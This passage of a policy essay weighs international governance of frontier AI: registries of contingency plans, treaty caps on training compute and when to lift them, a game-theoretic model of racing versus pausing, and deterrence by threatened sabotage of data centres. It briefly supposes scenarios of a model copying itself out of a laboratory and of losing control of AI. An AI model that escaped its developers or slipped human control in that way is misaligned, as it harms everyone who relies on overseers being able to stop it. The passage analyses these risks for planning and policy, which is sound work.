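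Mengesha proposes a registry of plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. Laboratories, cloud companies, operators of power grids and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then spot two organisations each waiting for the other to move first. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't follow their plan.

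Rivals could use part of this idea, because governments that disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do if it happened. Washington and Beijing have no authority above them to run a registry or hold a bond, and detailed plans might expose weaknesses. But the two governments could exchange short plans for a few scenarios alongside their new incident channel.

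### Limits, and when to lift them

If states went further and limited frontier AI, they would have to decide when the limit should end. Finke considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train any one model. None of the treaties in Finke's survey defines success and ends when the parties achieve it. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied state may leave. An AI agreement without such an end condition would have a serious gap, because governments will not want to give up the benefits of AI forever.

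Governments can agree to a cap for different reasons, one fearing runaway AI and another unemployment. They will then disagree about when it is safe to lift it. Finke rates several possible conditions:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to choose | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
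| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The conditions for lifting a limit on AI that are easiest to check are the least informative about the danger. A fixed end date could arrive before anyone has learned to control AI, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If lifting the limit depended on a period without incidents, a state that wanted to keep it could stage some.

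Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. The weak point is probably the end of the five years, because a state that expected to win a race could refuse every proposed condition.

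A fixed cap on computing power also becomes less restrictive over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years the same cap permits models that would once have needed 2⁵ = 32 times as much. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a cap, so states might have to lower it to keep AI's abilities from growing.

Checking a cap on training computation is easier than checking whether a model is safe, but still not simple. According to GCSP, rules or drafts in South Korea, China and the United States single out models trained with around 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so such a training run would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres do. Satellite images could show the building,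 but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors would need records from inside the building, and sales records to show that no large batch of chips had gone missing.

### Would self-interest be enough?

States would need fewer inspectors if each wanted to stop anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets out a model in which this can happen. Each of two states chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms both states by an amount C. A pausing state that wins runs no such risk.

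Suppose the two are equally capable, so each has a 50 per cent chance when both do the same thing. With the paper's value for technological uncertainty, 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to about 82 per cent. The formulas then give two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C exceeds 0.78 × 0.5 ÷ 0.15 − 1, or about 1.6.
- If the rival races, pausing is better once C exceeds 0.85 × 3.48 × 0.5 ÷ 0.15 − 1, or about 8.9.

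The same formulas give different results when one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice.

| | Both race | Neither of these | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: each does what it expects the other to do | C above 8.9 |
| One state well ahead | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | C above 3.6 |

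A government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good would therefore pause out of self-interest, even without a treaty. Ten does not seem high, since losing control might mean extinction.

However, the result depends on generous assumptions. In the model, a mutual pause carries no risk and causes no delay, and one of the two states still ends up with safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might delay cures and profits for years, or let a third country catch up. Both states in the model also agree on C and on the 15 per cent risk. If a government trusted its engineers and put the risk at 5 per cent, but still expected racing to help it as much, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 6.8. The model also leaves out cheating, since neither state can pretend to pause. The paper itself names other simplifications, such as a single decision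 by two players, each treated as a single decision-maker.

The paper cites expert statements, opinion polls and the political response since 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. The political response has been less steady than this suggests. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and the network of safety institutes has dropped "safety" from its name.

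### Countries without leading laboratories

A two-player model leaves out nearly every country. Most will never train a frontier AI model, but someone in any of them could use an open-weight one to attack a hospital abroad. If that country has nobody who can investigate, or even answer calls from abroad, an agreement between the great powers will not help much. Finke includes a right to withdraw largely because an outsider might build up computing power while the members hold back.

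The computing needed to take part in testing is fairly cheap. The hacking exercise ran 119 tasks ten times each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per run. That is at most about 3 billion tokens per model, or about $6,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Skilled people are harder to find. A country needs engineers who can tell a weak model from a broken test, security staff who can trace an intrusion, and enough money to keep them from leaving for technology companies. It also needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

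Countries without a leading laboratory can still contribute. Kenya, which has none, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and helped test the agents in Kiswahili. It is the only African member of the testing network, which has no Latin American members.

These countries can take part in the United Nations' Global Dialogue. At its July 2026 meeting in Geneva, the Secretary-General named capacity as one of four priorities, along with safety, red lines and transparency, according to IISD. But the Dialogue cannot oblige rich countries to pay or companies to open their models. The ozone treaty created a fund for its poorer members, and a similar fund for AI could pay for testers and incident teams. Contributing would be in rich countries' own interest, since an early warning from Nairobi would protect them too.

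### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and lose control of the AI system if it fails. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop it. They could start with spying and secret cyberattacks on its training runs, then attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this will not make the attempt. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

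The threat of sabotage is attractive because it requires no goodwill and may restrain even a state that would break a treaty. Data centres are large and fragile, and are probably easier to damage than to defend.

But deterrence works only if the other side knows what will provoke an attack. Suppose Washington thinks the limit is a system that improves itself without human help, and Beijing thinks it is any training run above a certain size. An American company could cross the Chinese limit during ordinary work, and its government would take the response for unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise this and want states to make clear how they would escalate and to leave ordinary commercial AI alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* counts their strategy among the ways for states to coordinate on a moratorium, which seems right.

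Secret sabotage is a poor way to communicate a limit. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. For some time Iranian engineers seem to have blamed faulty equipment, so they could hardly have learned from the attack where the limit lay. Conversely, states that expect sabotage may mistake an accidental failure in an AI training run for an attack.

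The attacker also has to know when a rival has crossed the limit. METR had extensive private data from a cooperative company and could conclude only that some models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and it might be deciding whether to bomb a target. It would probably fall back on a limit it could observe from outside, such as the size of a data centre, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the models inside are.
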